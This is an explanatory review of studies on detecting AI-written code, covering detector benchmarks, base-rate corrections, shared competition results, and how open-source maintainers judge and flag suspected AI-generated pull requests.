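Detector scores from separate studies are hard to compare because the studies use different code. In *CodeMirage*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran ten detectors on one collection. They started with 10,000 human-written files in ten programming languages, from a dataset that predates the wide use of AI coding tools. They then had ten LLMs from six companies, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1, summarize each file and write new code from the summary. With reworded versions of the AI files, the collection has about 210,000 samples.

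Guo and colleagues also told the models how long each file should be, and rejected results that missed the target length or copied too much of the original. Controlling the length avoided an easy clue found in the collection of Xu, Ni and colleagues, where the AI functions were much shorter than the human ones.

For the test on familiar code, each detector was trained and tested on one programming language and one LLM at a time. Fine-tuned encoders had the highest F1 scores and probability tests the lowest. Detectors that used an unchanged encoder and trained only the classifier on top of it scored in between. Scores differed little between languages.

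The results were much worse when Guo and colleagues allowed only 1% false positives, with the detectors generally catching less than 30% of the AI files. A detector can have a high F1 score and still produce many false positives. For example, one that catches 90% of AI code and wrongly flags 10% of human code has an F1 of 0.9 on a balanced test.

CodeGPTSensor did far better than this on GPT-3.5's Python code, catching 99.1% of it with under 1% false positives. It trained on several hundred thousand functions, whereas each detector in CodeMirage had 700 human and 700 AI files per test. CodeMirage also used newer models and controlled for length. The two studies don't show which difference matters most. The newest models in CodeMirage date from early 2025, so its figures may not hold for models in use now.

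### Using a detector to measure AI use

Researchers can also use a detector to estimate how much code AI writes across a whole population. Daniotti et al. (*Science*, 2026) did this for Python code on GitHub.

The researchers first needed functions whose origin they knew. Most of the human-written ones dated from 2018, before capable code-writing models were available. Because programming styles change, the researchers added later functions from HumanEval, a family of public programming exercises. An earlier version of the study, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), reports about 4,000 human-written functions in total.

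One LLM described each human function in English, including its inputs and outputs, and a second LLM wrote a new function from the description. Every human function had an AI counterpart that did roughly the same job, so the detector couldn't separate the two groups by topic. Using two LLMs also made the new function less likely to resemble the original. The earlier version names GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini as the models that wrote the code.

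The researchers fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT, an encoder that also represents how values pass between variables. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 on functions held back from training. They report that accuracy was somewhat lower on code from newer models and from real conversations with LLMs, and that retraining on the newer models' code improved it.

They then applied the detector to 5 million functions from 31 million contributions made between 2019 and 2024. The contributions came from about 100,000 developers in the United States and samples of developers in five other countries. In the earlier version, they kept a function only if a contribution changed more than 80% of its lines, a rule that would exclude a one-line fix to an existing function.

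By the end of 2024, AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States. The estimates were 23 to 24% for Germany and France, 20% for India, and lower for Russia and China. Developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced.

Daniotti and co-authors also compared each developer's output over time. Moving from no AI use to 29% was associated with a 3.6% rise in the number of commits, or recorded sets of changes. The whole gain came from senior developers, whose commits rose by 6.2%. Early-career developers used AI more but showed no statistically significant change. The use of new combinations of software libraries followed the same pattern.

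The researchers suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes. They didn't test this explanation, and they leave the effect on code quality to future research. More commits don't necessarily mean better software. Still, the result suggests that a project's gains from AI code depend partly on who is using the model, and a detector that examines only the code doesn't measure the user's skill.

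### From the flagged share to the true share

The share of functions that a detector flags is not the share that AI wrote, because the detector flags some human code and misses some AI code. The flagged share has two parts:

flagged share = true-positive rate × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share).

Solving for the true share gives the correction that Daniotti and colleagues use:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

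The imaginary detector from earlier catches 90% of AI code and flags 5% of human code. If it flags 305 of 1,000 functions, the estimated share of AI-written functions is (0.305 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.30, or about 300 functions.

This works only if the detector makes mistakes at the same rates on the new code as on the labelled code. Suppose the true share is 30% but the error rates have changed, and the researchers still use 90% and 5% in the formula:

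| What has changed | Actual true-positive rate | Actual false-positive rate | Flagged share | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 5% | 30.5% | 30% |
| Newer models are harder to detect | 70% | 5% | 24.5% | 23% |
| People write more like AI | 90% | 10% | 34% | 34% |
| Both | 70% | 10% | 28% | 27% |

If researchers kept the old error rates, the detector's lower accuracy on newer models would therefore tend to make the corrected estimate of AI use too low. A change in human style could make it too high. If more programmers now declare types and write longer names than in 2018, the detector may flag more human code than it did in the training samples. The later HumanEval functions only partly address this problem because they are exercises, not code from ordinary projects.

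There is some evidence that the correction works on real code. In the earlier version of the study, the estimate for the United States was about 0% in 2020, as it should have been before AI coding tools were in general use. This doesn't show whether the false-positive rate rose afterwards. Part of any gap between countries could also come from differences in how people write code.

### Why a good estimate can't settle one case

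A detector can accurately estimate the share of AI-written code in a large collection even if most of its individual flags are wrong. Suppose it catches 60% of AI code and also flags 40% of human code. If AI wrote 30% of a million functions, the detector would flag 46% of them, and the formula would give (0.46 − 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.30. With that many functions, chance variation would move the estimate by only about a quarter of a percentage point, even though only 39% of the flags would be correct.

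The correction subtracts the expected number of mistakes but doesn't identify which flags are wrong. It can estimate a total, but it doesn't help a maintainer judge a particular contribution. With the better detector, applying the formula to a single function gives an impossible estimate, either 112% AI if the function is flagged or −6% if it isn't.

Even well-calibrated probability scores depend on the base rate too. Of the samples that the best classifier in *ChatGPT Code Detection* scored at about 90%, about 90% were AI-written, but this was on a test set that was half AI-written. At a base rate of 5%, the same score would correspond to a probability of about 32%.

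Testing several functions by the same person helps, but a small sample still leaves a lot of room for chance. When analyzing individual developers, Daniotti and colleagues averaged results over eight functions at a time. If a detector has a 5% false-positive rate and its mistakes are independent, there is a 34% chance that it will flag at least one of eight functions by someone who never uses AI. The mistakes may not be independent, since a detector could repeatedly flag a person whose style resembles AI code.

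This noise affected the study's results. When the researchers averaged over more functions, up to 20 at a time, the estimated link between AI use and output became stronger, as they would expect if errors in measuring each person's AI use had been lowering the estimate. A maintainer judging one pull request can't allow for such errors the way the researchers could when studying thousands of developers.

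## How detectors do on unfamiliar and mixed code

A project may receive code in a programming language, or for a type of program, that was absent from a detector's training data. It may also receive code written partly by a person and partly by a model. Detectors that are right more than 95% of the time on familiar code have done far worse in these conditions, often because they flagged human code as AI-written.

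### New languages and new kinds of program

*AICD Bench* was the largest test of AI-code detectors when it came out in 2026. It has about 2 million samples in nine programming languages, written by people and by 77 models from 11 families. It tests detectors on three tasks: telling human code from AI code, naming the model family that wrote a sample, and classifying samples as human, AI, hybrid or disguised.

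For the human-or-AI task, detectors train on 500,000 solutions to programming puzzles in Python, Java and C++. The million test samples add languages such as Go, PHP and JavaScript, and two other kinds of program: research code and general-purpose software. These are the average macro-F1 scores across the detectors:

| Kind of program | Programming language | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 0.63 |
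| Familiar | New | 0.42 |
| New | Familiar | 0.20 |
| New | New | 0.21 |

The average on familiar code was 0.63, but neural networks recognised AI code almost perfectly while some simpler detectors did badly. All the detectors did badly on new kinds of program. A new kind of program lowered scores more than a new language did, and once the kind of program was new, a new language made no further difference. Open-source projects mostly receive general-purpose software, so the last two rows are the most relevant to them.

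The cues that detectors rely on help to explain the drop. People who solve puzzles write tersely, with names like `li`, `cur` and `nums`, while models solving the same puzzles tend to use `answer`, `result` and `index`. Neural detectors also relied heavily on the standard opening lines of contest programs, and explanatory words often made them more likely to label code as AI-written. But people who write software for others to maintain also explain their code and choose descriptive names. A detector whose only human training examples are puzzle solutions could easily mistake their work for AI output.

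### How a detector can do worse than guessing

On the full human-or-AI test, the six neural detectors scored between 0.26 and 0.34, below the 0.46 a coin flip would score. Six simpler detectors that use features from the syntax tree all scored 0.1802.

Such a low score is possible because macro-F1 depends on how common each label is. Suppose a detector gives every sample the same label, and that label is correct for a share *s* of the samples. The detector finds every sample of that class, and a share *s* of its answers are right, so its F1 for the class is 2*s*/(1 + *s*). Its F1 for the other class is zero. Averaging the two gives

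macro-F1 = *s*/(1 + *s*).

*AICD Bench* reports a score of 0.4383 for always giving the more common label, so 78% of the test samples have that label. Always giving the rarer label, which is right for the other 22%, scores 0.22/1.22, or 0.180. The six detectors got this same score, so they must have given every sample the rarer label.

The label must have been "AI", because some human samples fooled every detector and no AI sample did. If the six had always answered "human", they would have been right about every human sample. AI code must therefore be the 22%.

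A related dataset has almost the same split. In the master's thesis *Detecting Machine-Generated Code in Multiple Programming Languages and Domains*, Khamitov (2026) counted the labels in 1,000 test samples that the same research group had released for a competition. People had written 77.7% of the samples and models 22.3%.

| Strategy | Macro-F1 when 22% of samples are AI-written |
|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.46 |
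| Always answer "human" | 0.44 |
| Always answer "AI" | 0.18 |

The average score of about 0.20 on new kinds of program is close to the score in the bottom row. If the mix of labels for those programs is similar, the typical detector classified nearly all of them as AI-written.

The samples that every detector got wrong were all written by humans. Six of the detectors call everything AI, so no AI sample could be misclassified by all of them, and the lack of AI code among the shared errors is no evidence of skill. *AICD Bench* takes it as a sign that detectors recognise AI code well and struggle with the variety of human code. The human samples are more informative, because every other detector got them wrong too. They include short contest scripts and a class of standard helper code with a few comments. When the researchers read such samples, they found no consistent signs of AI writing.

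The best of the trained detectors, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, scored 0.43. The researchers say it learned naming habits that carry over between languages, but a detector that called nearly everything human would have scored almost the same.

Only general-purpose LLMs clearly did better than random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, scored 0.57 when the researchers simply asked it who wrote the code, and 0.62 when the prompt also listed typical signs of each source. The same list lowered the score of a smaller Google model, Gemma 3, from 0.58 to 0.55. Both models classified only a 5% sample of the test set.

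### The same problem as a competition

SemEval is a yearly series of competitions for language-processing systems. Task 13 in 2026 had the same design as *AICD Bench* and was run by several of the same researchers. Teams got 500,000 puzzle solutions to train on, 91.5% of them in Python and the rest in C++ and Java. The test set of another 500,000 samples added five languages, research code and production software. The organisers' baseline, a fine-tuned encoder called CodeBERT, scored 0.305.

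The better teams scored much higher. Ispas and Nisioi came sixth of 81 teams with 0.737 (*Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, 2026), and Skurla, Macko and Simko came tenth with 0.698 (*mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, 2026). Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken submitted a system that scored 0.73, and they report 0.789 for their best run (*Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, 2026).

Choosing a better threshold greatly improved some teams' scores. Skurla and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Gemma 3 that scored 0.48 when it flagged every sample it rated more likely AI than human. Without retraining the model, they raised the score to 0.70 by flagging only samples with an AI probability of 1.0. The model was already better at ranking samples from human to AI than its first score suggested, but it had been flagging far too many. Thenmozhi D., Adithya S and colleagues (2026) likewise raised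 their score from 0.47 to 0.56 by recalibrating after training.

Without such a correction, a flag could be worthless. *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that caught 88% of AI samples, but only 22% of its flags were correct. If about 22% of all the samples were AI-written, as in the released sample, random flags would have been correct just as often.

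Large models and light training also seem to have helped. Berdichevsky and colleagues took general-purpose LLMs and fine-tuned them gently, going through the data only once and using equal numbers of samples from each language. They reasoned that longer training would make the models specialise in Python puzzles. Their results for three sizes of model, measured in parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, were:

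| Model size | Macro-F1 on familiar code | Macro-F1 on the competition test |
|---|---|---|
| 72 billion parameters | 0.996 | 0.789 |
| 32 billion parameters | 0.994 | 0.760 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.991 | 0.450 |

The three detectors are almost equally good on familiar code, but on the competition test the smallest does about as well as chance. Results on familiar code alone therefore give a buyer little basis for choosing among them.

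Balancing the languages makes sense because the same clue can suggest AI in one language and a human in another. Ispas and Nisioi found that AI samples in the training data were longer than human ones in Python but shorter in C++ and Java. They trained on two languages at a time and tested on the third, and set separate thresholds for different languages. Their best detector still made more mistakes in new languages. Its error rate was 19% in C and 20% in JavaScript, compared with 14% in C++ and Java. They didn't measure how much each part of their method contributed.

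Detectors worked better across programming languages when they relied mainly on comments rather than code. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, tried three pretrained encoders that scored 0.95 to 0.98 on familiar code and 0.25 to 0.49 on a sample of the test. They then built a simple classifier with three features: the share of lines that are comments, the share of words in those comments that are verbs, and the number of syntax errors near the end of a sample. It scored 0.65 on familiar code and 0.64 on the test. Khamitov's best detector also reads only comments, and it scored 0.64 in the competition. These detectors are less accurate on familiar code but more consistent. They would probably still flag people who document their work well, and they have little evidence to use when a patch has no comments.

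Part of the success came from stray text that a project would rarely see. In about 5,000 training samples, the AI code began with a line containing only the name of its language, such as "python", apparently because the model was imitating the formatting of a chat reply. Yotkova and colleagues started with a system that labelled everything human and raised its score by 0.05 just by flagging this line. In a Python file, a line containing only `python` normally stops the program with an error, so any contributor who runs the code would remove it.

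### Why the competition scores are higher

CodeBERT scored 0.305 as the baseline in the competition and 0.286 in *AICD Bench*, so the two tests seem about equally hard. The teams scored higher because of what they did beyond the standard training.

*AICD Bench* trained its detectors in a standard way to show that the test worked, not to get the best possible results. Its low scores therefore show how well a detector trained on one kind of code works when applied unchanged to another. The competitors tried many models and thresholds. They also had 1,000 labelled samples from the test set, which Skurla and colleagues used to choose which version of their model to keep, as the rules allowed. The competition shows that careful tuning recovers much of the loss, at least for people who have some labelled examples of the code they will face.

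Even a score of 0.79 would be a weak basis for rejecting contributions. Different combinations of errors can produce that score. For example, a detector could get it by catching 70% of AI code and flagging 11% of human code, when 22% of the samples are AI-written. If a project received 1,000 contributions and AI had written 50 of them, this detector would flag 35 of those 50 and about 105 of the 950 written by people, so about three in four flags would be wrong.

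### Students' own work

Orenstrakh and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text in Computing Education*, tested eight detectors on work that computing students had submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero, a popular commercial detector, wrongly flagged 52 of 114 submissions. The detectors were also less accurate on code than on English prose. Both the detectors and the models have changed since, so the GPTZero figure is not an estimate of its error rate today.

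A 2024 study by Pan and colleagues, also aimed at programming courses, similarly found that general-purpose detectors did about as well as chance on code, according to Chauhan and Nur (2026) in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*.

Chauhan and Nur's own detector, designed for code, did better but still flagged 24% of human samples. If it made mistakes at the same rate on student work, an instructor with 100 honest students would get about 24 false accusations from a single assignment. Chauhan and Nur say that a person must review the result before it has serious consequences. Their reported macro-F1 of 0.845 isn't comparable with scores on the official test, although it looks like the best in the competition, because their error rates for the two classes are consistent with each other only if half the test samples were AI-written.

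### Files with more than one author

In its last task, *AICD Bench* asks detectors to separate four kinds of code. The best detector, a fine-tuned encoder called ModernBERT, had a macro-F1 of 0.62. Each row below shows how it labelled samples of one kind:

| True origin | Labelled human | Labelled AI | Labelled hybrid | Labelled disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 77% | 7% | 15% | 1% |
| AI | 3% | 78% | 13% | 6% |
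| Hybrid | 2% | 58% | 39% | 1% |
| Disguised as human | 7% | 19% | 2% | 72% |

The detector called most hybrid samples AI. Whether this is a mistake depends on the definition of AI-written code. Many of these samples are human-written programs that Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, had completely rewritten. Little of the original wording may remain, and either label would suit a project that refuses any LLM text.

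For such a project, the detector would miss only 2% of hybrid code, but it would also wrongly flag a lot of code that people wrote themselves, because 23% of human samples got one of the three other labels. If 50 of 1,000 contributions were hybrid and people had written the rest unaided, the detector would flag about 49 of the 50 and about 221 of the other 950, so only 18% of its flags would be correct.

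A project that accepts expert-assisted code but refuses wholly generated code would have the opposite problem, because it needs to tell hybrid code from AI code, which this detector got wrong more often than right. In the competition's version of the task, Skurla and colleagues scored 0.69, and hybrid code was again their weakest class. Most of the confusion was between hybrid and AI code.

Deliberate disguise also makes detection harder, since the detector took 7% of disguised samples for human work, compared with 3% of ordinary AI samples.

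The detectors scored much lower on code from new sources. Half of the test samples came from the same sources as the training data and half from new ones. The average macro-F1 across all the detectors was 0.37 on the familiar sources and 0.12 on the new ones.

### Finding the AI-written lines

Enforcing a rule about the amount of AI code in a file requires a detector that can identify which lines AI wrote. Patterson and colleagues built the HybridCodeAuthorship test set to measure how well detectors do this.

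They started with Python files published on GitHub by 2019. An LLM chose passages in each file, replaced them with comments describing what the missing code should do, and then wrote new code to match the comments. A program compared the result with the original and labelled every new line as AI-written. The researchers did this with three models and left a tenth of the files unchanged, so that a detector couldn't rely on every file containing AI code. The dataset has 10,488 files and 2.8 million lines, 17% of them AI-written.

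They tested two detectors. DroidDetect, an encoder trained on a large collection of human and AI code, caught about 99% of the AI-written lines that contained more than brackets, comments or similar trivia, but it did so by flagging almost everything. Humans had written between 73% and 94% of the flagged lines, depending on which model wrote the AI lines.

The other detector, AIGCode Detector, tests how predictable code is, much as DetectGPT does. Patterson and colleagues rank it well ahead of DroidDetect, with an F1 of up to 0.56, but the two detectors' scores don't seem to be calculated the same way. In one test, AIGCode Detector has a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 0.54, a recall (the share of AI code caught) of 0.56 and an F1 of 0.48. The F1 for a single class always lies between its precision and its recall, so these figures must be averages over human and AI code,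 whereas DroidDetect's figures are consistent with scores for AI code alone.

Guessing gives an average recall of 0.50 across the two classes, and AIGCode Detector's average recall ranged from 0.49 to 0.57. Neither detector could usefully identify the AI-written lines.

Single lines are a very hard test for detectors built to judge whole samples, but both detectors generally scored lower on longer passages made by grouping neighbouring lines by the same author. So far, a maintainer can't reliably tell from the code which parts of a file came from a model.

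### Do detectors have a half-life?

A detector trained on the output of one generation of models may fail on the next. In *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, Djire (2026) compares this to radioactive decay. The experiment used 18 programming problems, each with one human solution and one from each of seven AI tools, including ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and Code Llama.

Two detectors made for code, DetectCodeGPT and GPT-Sniffer, labelled every sample AI-written. Their accuracy was 50% only because half the samples in each comparison were AI-written. Djire points out that this figure hides the failure, since random guessing would give the same result. GPTZero did only slightly better than these two detectors.

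Djire also asked eight general-purpose LLMs who had written each program. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, did well, with an F1 for human code between 0.75 and 0.95 depending on the AI tool. But its F1 fell to between 0.25 and 0.40 when the prompt included instructions to study the names, comments and purpose of the code before answering. The same instructions helped some other models. Gemini 3 Flash classified only 8% of the samples correctly when the AI code came from Amazon's CodeWhisperer. A score so far below chance suggests that it could tell the two sources apart but swapped their labels.

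These results confirm that detectors transfer poorly, but they don't measure a half-life, because Djire tested each detector only once, on one set of samples. Measuring a half-life would require testing the same detector on code from successive generations of models and recording how fast its accuracy falls. Age doesn't explain the failures either. GPT-Sniffer's developers built it to recognise ChatGPT's code, but it failed in the comparison with ChatGPT as it did with every other tool. A change in the type of code or how it was collected is at least as likely a cause.

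GPT-5-mini's success is also uncertain, because every comparison uses the same 18 human programs. Even a detector that got all 18 right could wrongly flag as many as 15% of human programs in general, at 95% confidence. The samples come from a public dataset published in 2024, so the newer LLMs may have seen some of them in training.

### How recent the AI code is

All of these tests use AI code that is old by late 2026, and none includes code by a model released that year. Djire's samples come from tools of about 2023. The newest models in *AICD Bench* date from the middle of 2025, including an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral's coding model Devstral. The competition drew on largely the same collections. HybridCodeAuthorship used Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-OSS-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

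The AI samples in these tests mostly come from a model that answered a prompt, continued a file or rewrote one. People now also use coding agents, which test and revise their code before anyone sees it. This might remove some of the clues that detectors rely on or introduce new ones. A project buying a detector today would need to know its false-positive rate on software like the project's own and its detection rate on code from current agents, but none of these tests provides either figure.

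## Whether developers and maintainers can recognise AI-written code

A project without a reliable detector can let its maintainers judge whether code is AI-written. Some maintainers already close pull requests because the code looks AI-generated to them. In an early experiment, developers who saw only the code guessed no better than chance. Maintainers usually have more information than the code alone, but there is no good measurement of how often they are right.

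### Judging from the code alone

In April 2023, Xu, Ni and colleagues sent developers with three to five years' experience a questionnaire containing 20 functions and asked them to identify which ten were written by people and which ten by GPT-3.5. The functions, with comments removed, were a random sample from the collection the researchers had built for their detector. They sent out 30 questionnaires for each language and got back 21 for Python and 23 for Java.

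The developers were right 50% of the time for Python and 49.75% for Java. They mistook 58.86% of the AI functions for human work and attributed the other 41% to ChatGPT. They also attributed 41.59% of the human functions to ChatGPT, so their answers did not help identify the source.

Thirty-one developers explained how they had tried to identify ChatGPT's code. They mentioned coding style 18 times, the code's logic 15 times and intuition five times. One thought that ChatGPT used long variable names, and another thought that it repeated words from the function's name and parameters. Several thought that its functions did simpler things.

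The researchers' detector did well on the same collection even without comments, so there were detectable differences between the AI-written and human-written code. But the detector had trained on several hundred thousand labelled functions, while the developers had no practice examples.

Like the detector's scores, this result is now mostly of historical interest. Developers have read far more AI code since 2023, and 20 functions per language is a small sample, so a maintainer today might do better or worse.

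People may also not consider that code could be AI-written. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 28 participants, most of them students, repaired bugs in Java programs that GitHub Copilot had largely written. The researchers told only half of them where the code came from. Of the 14 who weren't told, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised it was AI-generated. The code included some mistakes a person would be unlikely to make, such as giving a lion feathers in a zoo management program. However, only eight of the 28 had used Copilot before, so most had little experience of the kind of code it produces.

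### What else a maintainer sees

Besides the code, a pull request has a description, an account history and often a conversation. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report in *Plausible Is Not Enough* that reviewers infer authorship from the description, the tests, the contributor's behaviour and any signs that someone has adapted the code by hand.

Suppose the page fix comes from a two-day-old account that has sent similar requests to 30 other projects. The description of the one-line change is four paragraphs long. When the maintainer asks why the test uses 30 products, the contributor replies with a fluent explanation of a different function. Anyone might have written the line itself, but with these signs few maintainers would doubt that a model was involved.

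Knowing the project also helps maintainers recognise AI-written code. They may notice that a patch fixes a bug that can't occur, or repeats work someone else has already submitted. But these are signs that the contributor doesn't know the project, and many beginners don't know it either.

Some of this surrounding information can be a better sign of AI authorship than the code itself. In *Agent or Human?* (2026), Horikawa, Li and colleagues trained detectors on commits from 1,226 GitHub projects after removing the signatures that coding agents leave. Their best detector had an AUROC of 0.859 when it used the commit message and the size of the change as well as the code. With the code changes alone, the best AUROC was 0.716. Commit messages differed most clearly, with a typical length of 73 words for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ten for people.

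Unlike the tests in the previous section, this test used commits that recent agents made in real projects, up to August 2026. Signed agent commits made up 5.9% of the total, and at that base rate only about a third of the best detector's flags were correct. The true share of correct flags may be somewhat higher, because the "human" commits probably include unsigned agent work.

These were programs, and a person who can ask questions might do better. But a long message is only indirect evidence about the code, because someone could write the page fix by hand and ask a chatbot to write the description.

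Horikawa and colleagues also describe a dispute that the available evidence can't settle. The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, calling it likely AI-generated. Its commits had no agent signature, and the contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but they had no special knowledge of how the contributor had worked.

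The two sides may also have meant different things by "AI-generated", since autocompletion by a language model counts under the widest definition but not under the narrowest.

### What a suspicion does to a review

Maintainers may misjudge whether AI wrote a contribution, so it matters how their suspicion affects the rest of the review. Researchers have tested this by showing people the same code with different labels for its origin. These experiments can't measure whether people recognise AI code, because the researchers tell participants, sometimes falsely, whether AI wrote it.

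In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) showed 32 software practitioners code that was all written by humans before the release of ChatGPT. They told the practitioners that an AI tool had written certain passages, and varied which passages had this label. An eye tracker showed that the practitioners looked at labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was complicated. However, their eyes moved over the code in steps of about the same length whether or not a passage was labelled, which the researchers take to mean that they read the labelled passages no more thoroughly.

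Twenty of the 32 said that the label hadn't changed what they looked for, but others judged the code differently. One game developer would assume that a person had a reason for writing strangely complex code, but would find the same code suspicious if an AI had written it. A maintainer who thinks this way could treat an unusual but sensible choice as a fault.

In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches for each of four security flaws. LLMs had written every patch, but after each choice the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two, and let them choose again. Most participants ignored this information. Those who switched tended to choose the supposedly human patch, and some admitted that its origin was the reason.

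Reviewers who use AI themselves may not mark down code for having an AI label. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code. The researchers randomly assigned each piece a note stating whether its author had used AI and whether the author was junior or senior. The AI label made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or its author. The engineers rated both lower when the author was labelled junior, although the code was the same.

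Almost all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code. Butler and colleagues summarize an earlier study at a large Chinese technology company, in which reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, but the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have overlooked the label, which was part of a short commit message. The engineers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on code with the AI label, and in 7 of 236 on code without it.

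Other results are mixed too. Rahman, Alam and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when they were labelled as machine-made. In a 2026 experiment with 385 developers, a human or AI label had no statistically supported effect on whether they accepted a revision. The developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

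Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and about 65% said that they initially trusted an AI-authored pull request less than a human-authored one. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 44% said they would block an AI-authored request, compared with 19% for a human-authored one. These figures are self-reported. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, which also asked reviewers to compare the two, warns that the AI-made changes its reviewers remembered may have been worse or riskier than the human-made ones, so some of the distrust may be deserved.

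If maintainers act this way, a person whose work they mistake for AI output will have to provide more evidence for the same code. But knowing that AI wrote some code can help a reviewer. In the experiment with the zoo program, participants who knew about Copilot fixed 57.7% of the bugs, while the others fixed 44.6%. Each group had only 14 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### The pull requests that maintainers call slop

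Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop". Maintainers often mark a pull request by adding a label or changing its title, so the researchers searched labels and titles for terms such as "slop" and "AI spam".

The search found 1,959 pull requests. One of the researchers checked them all and removed 173, including some where "slop" meant something else. This left 1,786 pull requests, about 91% of the results, by 1,074 contributors in 76 projects. A maintainer had flagged each of these, but the check didn't establish that AI had written the code.

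The earliest flagged request dates from July 2024. The monthly number rose sharply from autumn 2025 and peaked at 342 in May 2026. Half of the 76 projects had fewer than five flagged requests. About 42% of the cases came from two projects, Hugging Face's machine-learning library Transformers (454) and Click, a Python library for command-line programs (291).

Projects closed 97.9% of the flagged requests without merging them, half of them within about six hours. They merged 11, and 27 were still open. Maintainers did nearly all the flagging and 90% of the closing, so the closures mostly reflect the same judgement as the flags and don't independently confirm it.

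Size would not have distinguished the typical flagged pull request from an ordinary one. The median flagged request had one commit and changed two files, the same medians as in a 2014 study of ordinary pull requests. Projects in that study merged about 85% of the requests.

### The reasons maintainers gave

Seven requests disappeared from GitHub before the researchers could read them. For the rest, they sorted the reasons that maintainers had posted into 23 types, plus a category for no reason:

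| Kind of reason | Reasons and number of requests | Total | Total without Transformers and Click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick checks | AI signature 7; build failure 42; insufficient verification 67 | 116 | 109 |
| Bad code | Possibly malicious 3; incorrect fix 64 | 67 | 58 |
| Already done | Issue already fixed 18; duplicate 76; replaced by another request 12 | 106 | 63 |
| Unaware of the project | Issue assigned to someone else 15; imagined fault or undiscussed feature 46; trivial 5; pointless 92 | 158 | 117 |
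| Unreasonable change | Wrong size 37; poor quality 36; inconsistent 49; makes no sense 122 | 244 | 206 |
| Broken rules | AI policy 141; other guidelines 88; misuse of the project 13 | 242 | 189 |
| The contributor | Never replied 20; account profile 82 | 102 | 84 |
| The maintainer's own view | Opposed to AI code 9; "looks AI to me" 117 | 126 | 85 |
| No reason | 439 | 439 | 100 |

Because one request can have several reasons, the totals count reasons and not requests.

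Two of the most common reasons, an AI policy violation and "looks AI to me", depend on the contribution's origin. Maintainers gave these reasons 258 times in total. Some of the policies allow AI under certain conditions, such as disclosing its use, and the contributor had broken one of them, but the maintainer still had to believe that AI was involved.

A maintainer can check four other reasons without knowing who wrote the code. Build failures (42), duplicates (76), incorrect fixes (64) and insufficient verification (67) total 249, close to the total for the origin-based reasons. Without Transformers and Click, the origin-based reasons fall to 169 and the checkable ones to 208, so which group is larger depends on whether those two projects are included.

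Many of the remaining reasons don't require knowing the origin either. A maintainer can call a change pointless or nonsensical whether a person or a model wrote it. If the project's goal is good code, these objections are enough to reject the request. But the lists can't show what maintainers noticed first. Raskin and colleagues warn that people give reasons afterwards and may prefer respectable ones to a hunch. A maintainer may also have looked harder for faults after suspecting AI.

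Bots also gave reasons, and 54 times the reason was that the request looked AI-generated. A bot at Refined GitHub, a browser extension, invites contributors to add a screenshot or video if they are human and have tested their change. A maintainer can check this evidence of testing, but it doesn't prove that a person wrote the code.

It isn't clear how often maintainers gave no reason. Raskin and colleagues write that maintainers gave none for most of the requests, but they count only 439 such cases, a quarter of the 1,779 requests they could still read. Some requests must be missing from the count, because the maintainers' and bots' reasons together make only 1,760 entries, and one request can have several. The share without a reason could be anywhere from a quarter to more than half. Transformers and Click supplied 339 of the 439 cases, so the count mainly reflects how those two projects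 work.

### Why nobody can calculate the maintainers' error rate

Calculating how often maintainers wrongly flag human code would require knowing whether AI or a person wrote each flagged request, and how many human-written requests the maintainers didn't flag. Suppose AI had written 90% of the 1,786 flagged requests and people had written the other 179. The maintainers' false-positive rate would be 10% if they had handled 1,790 human-written requests in total, but 0.1% if they had handled 179,000.

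The study doesn't provide either number. Contributors disclosed AI use in only about 15% of the flagged requests, and for most of the rest the main evidence of origin is the maintainer's opinion. The study also didn't collect requests that maintainers didn't flag, so it can't show how much AI-written code they missed. Some maintainers may have recognised AI-written code and merged it without flagging it because it was good.

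Only 4.1% of the contributors' requests led to a protest, which Raskin and colleagues see as partial reassurance that maintainers weren't mistaking beginners' work for AI output. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because newcomers whose requests are closed within hours may leave without protesting. If one in five wrongly flagged contributors protested and nobody else did, a protest rate of 4.1% would mean that about 20% of the flags were wrong. Every protest could also have come from someone who had used AI. The researchers also counted requests to reopen and angry replies as protests, so not every protester denied using AI.

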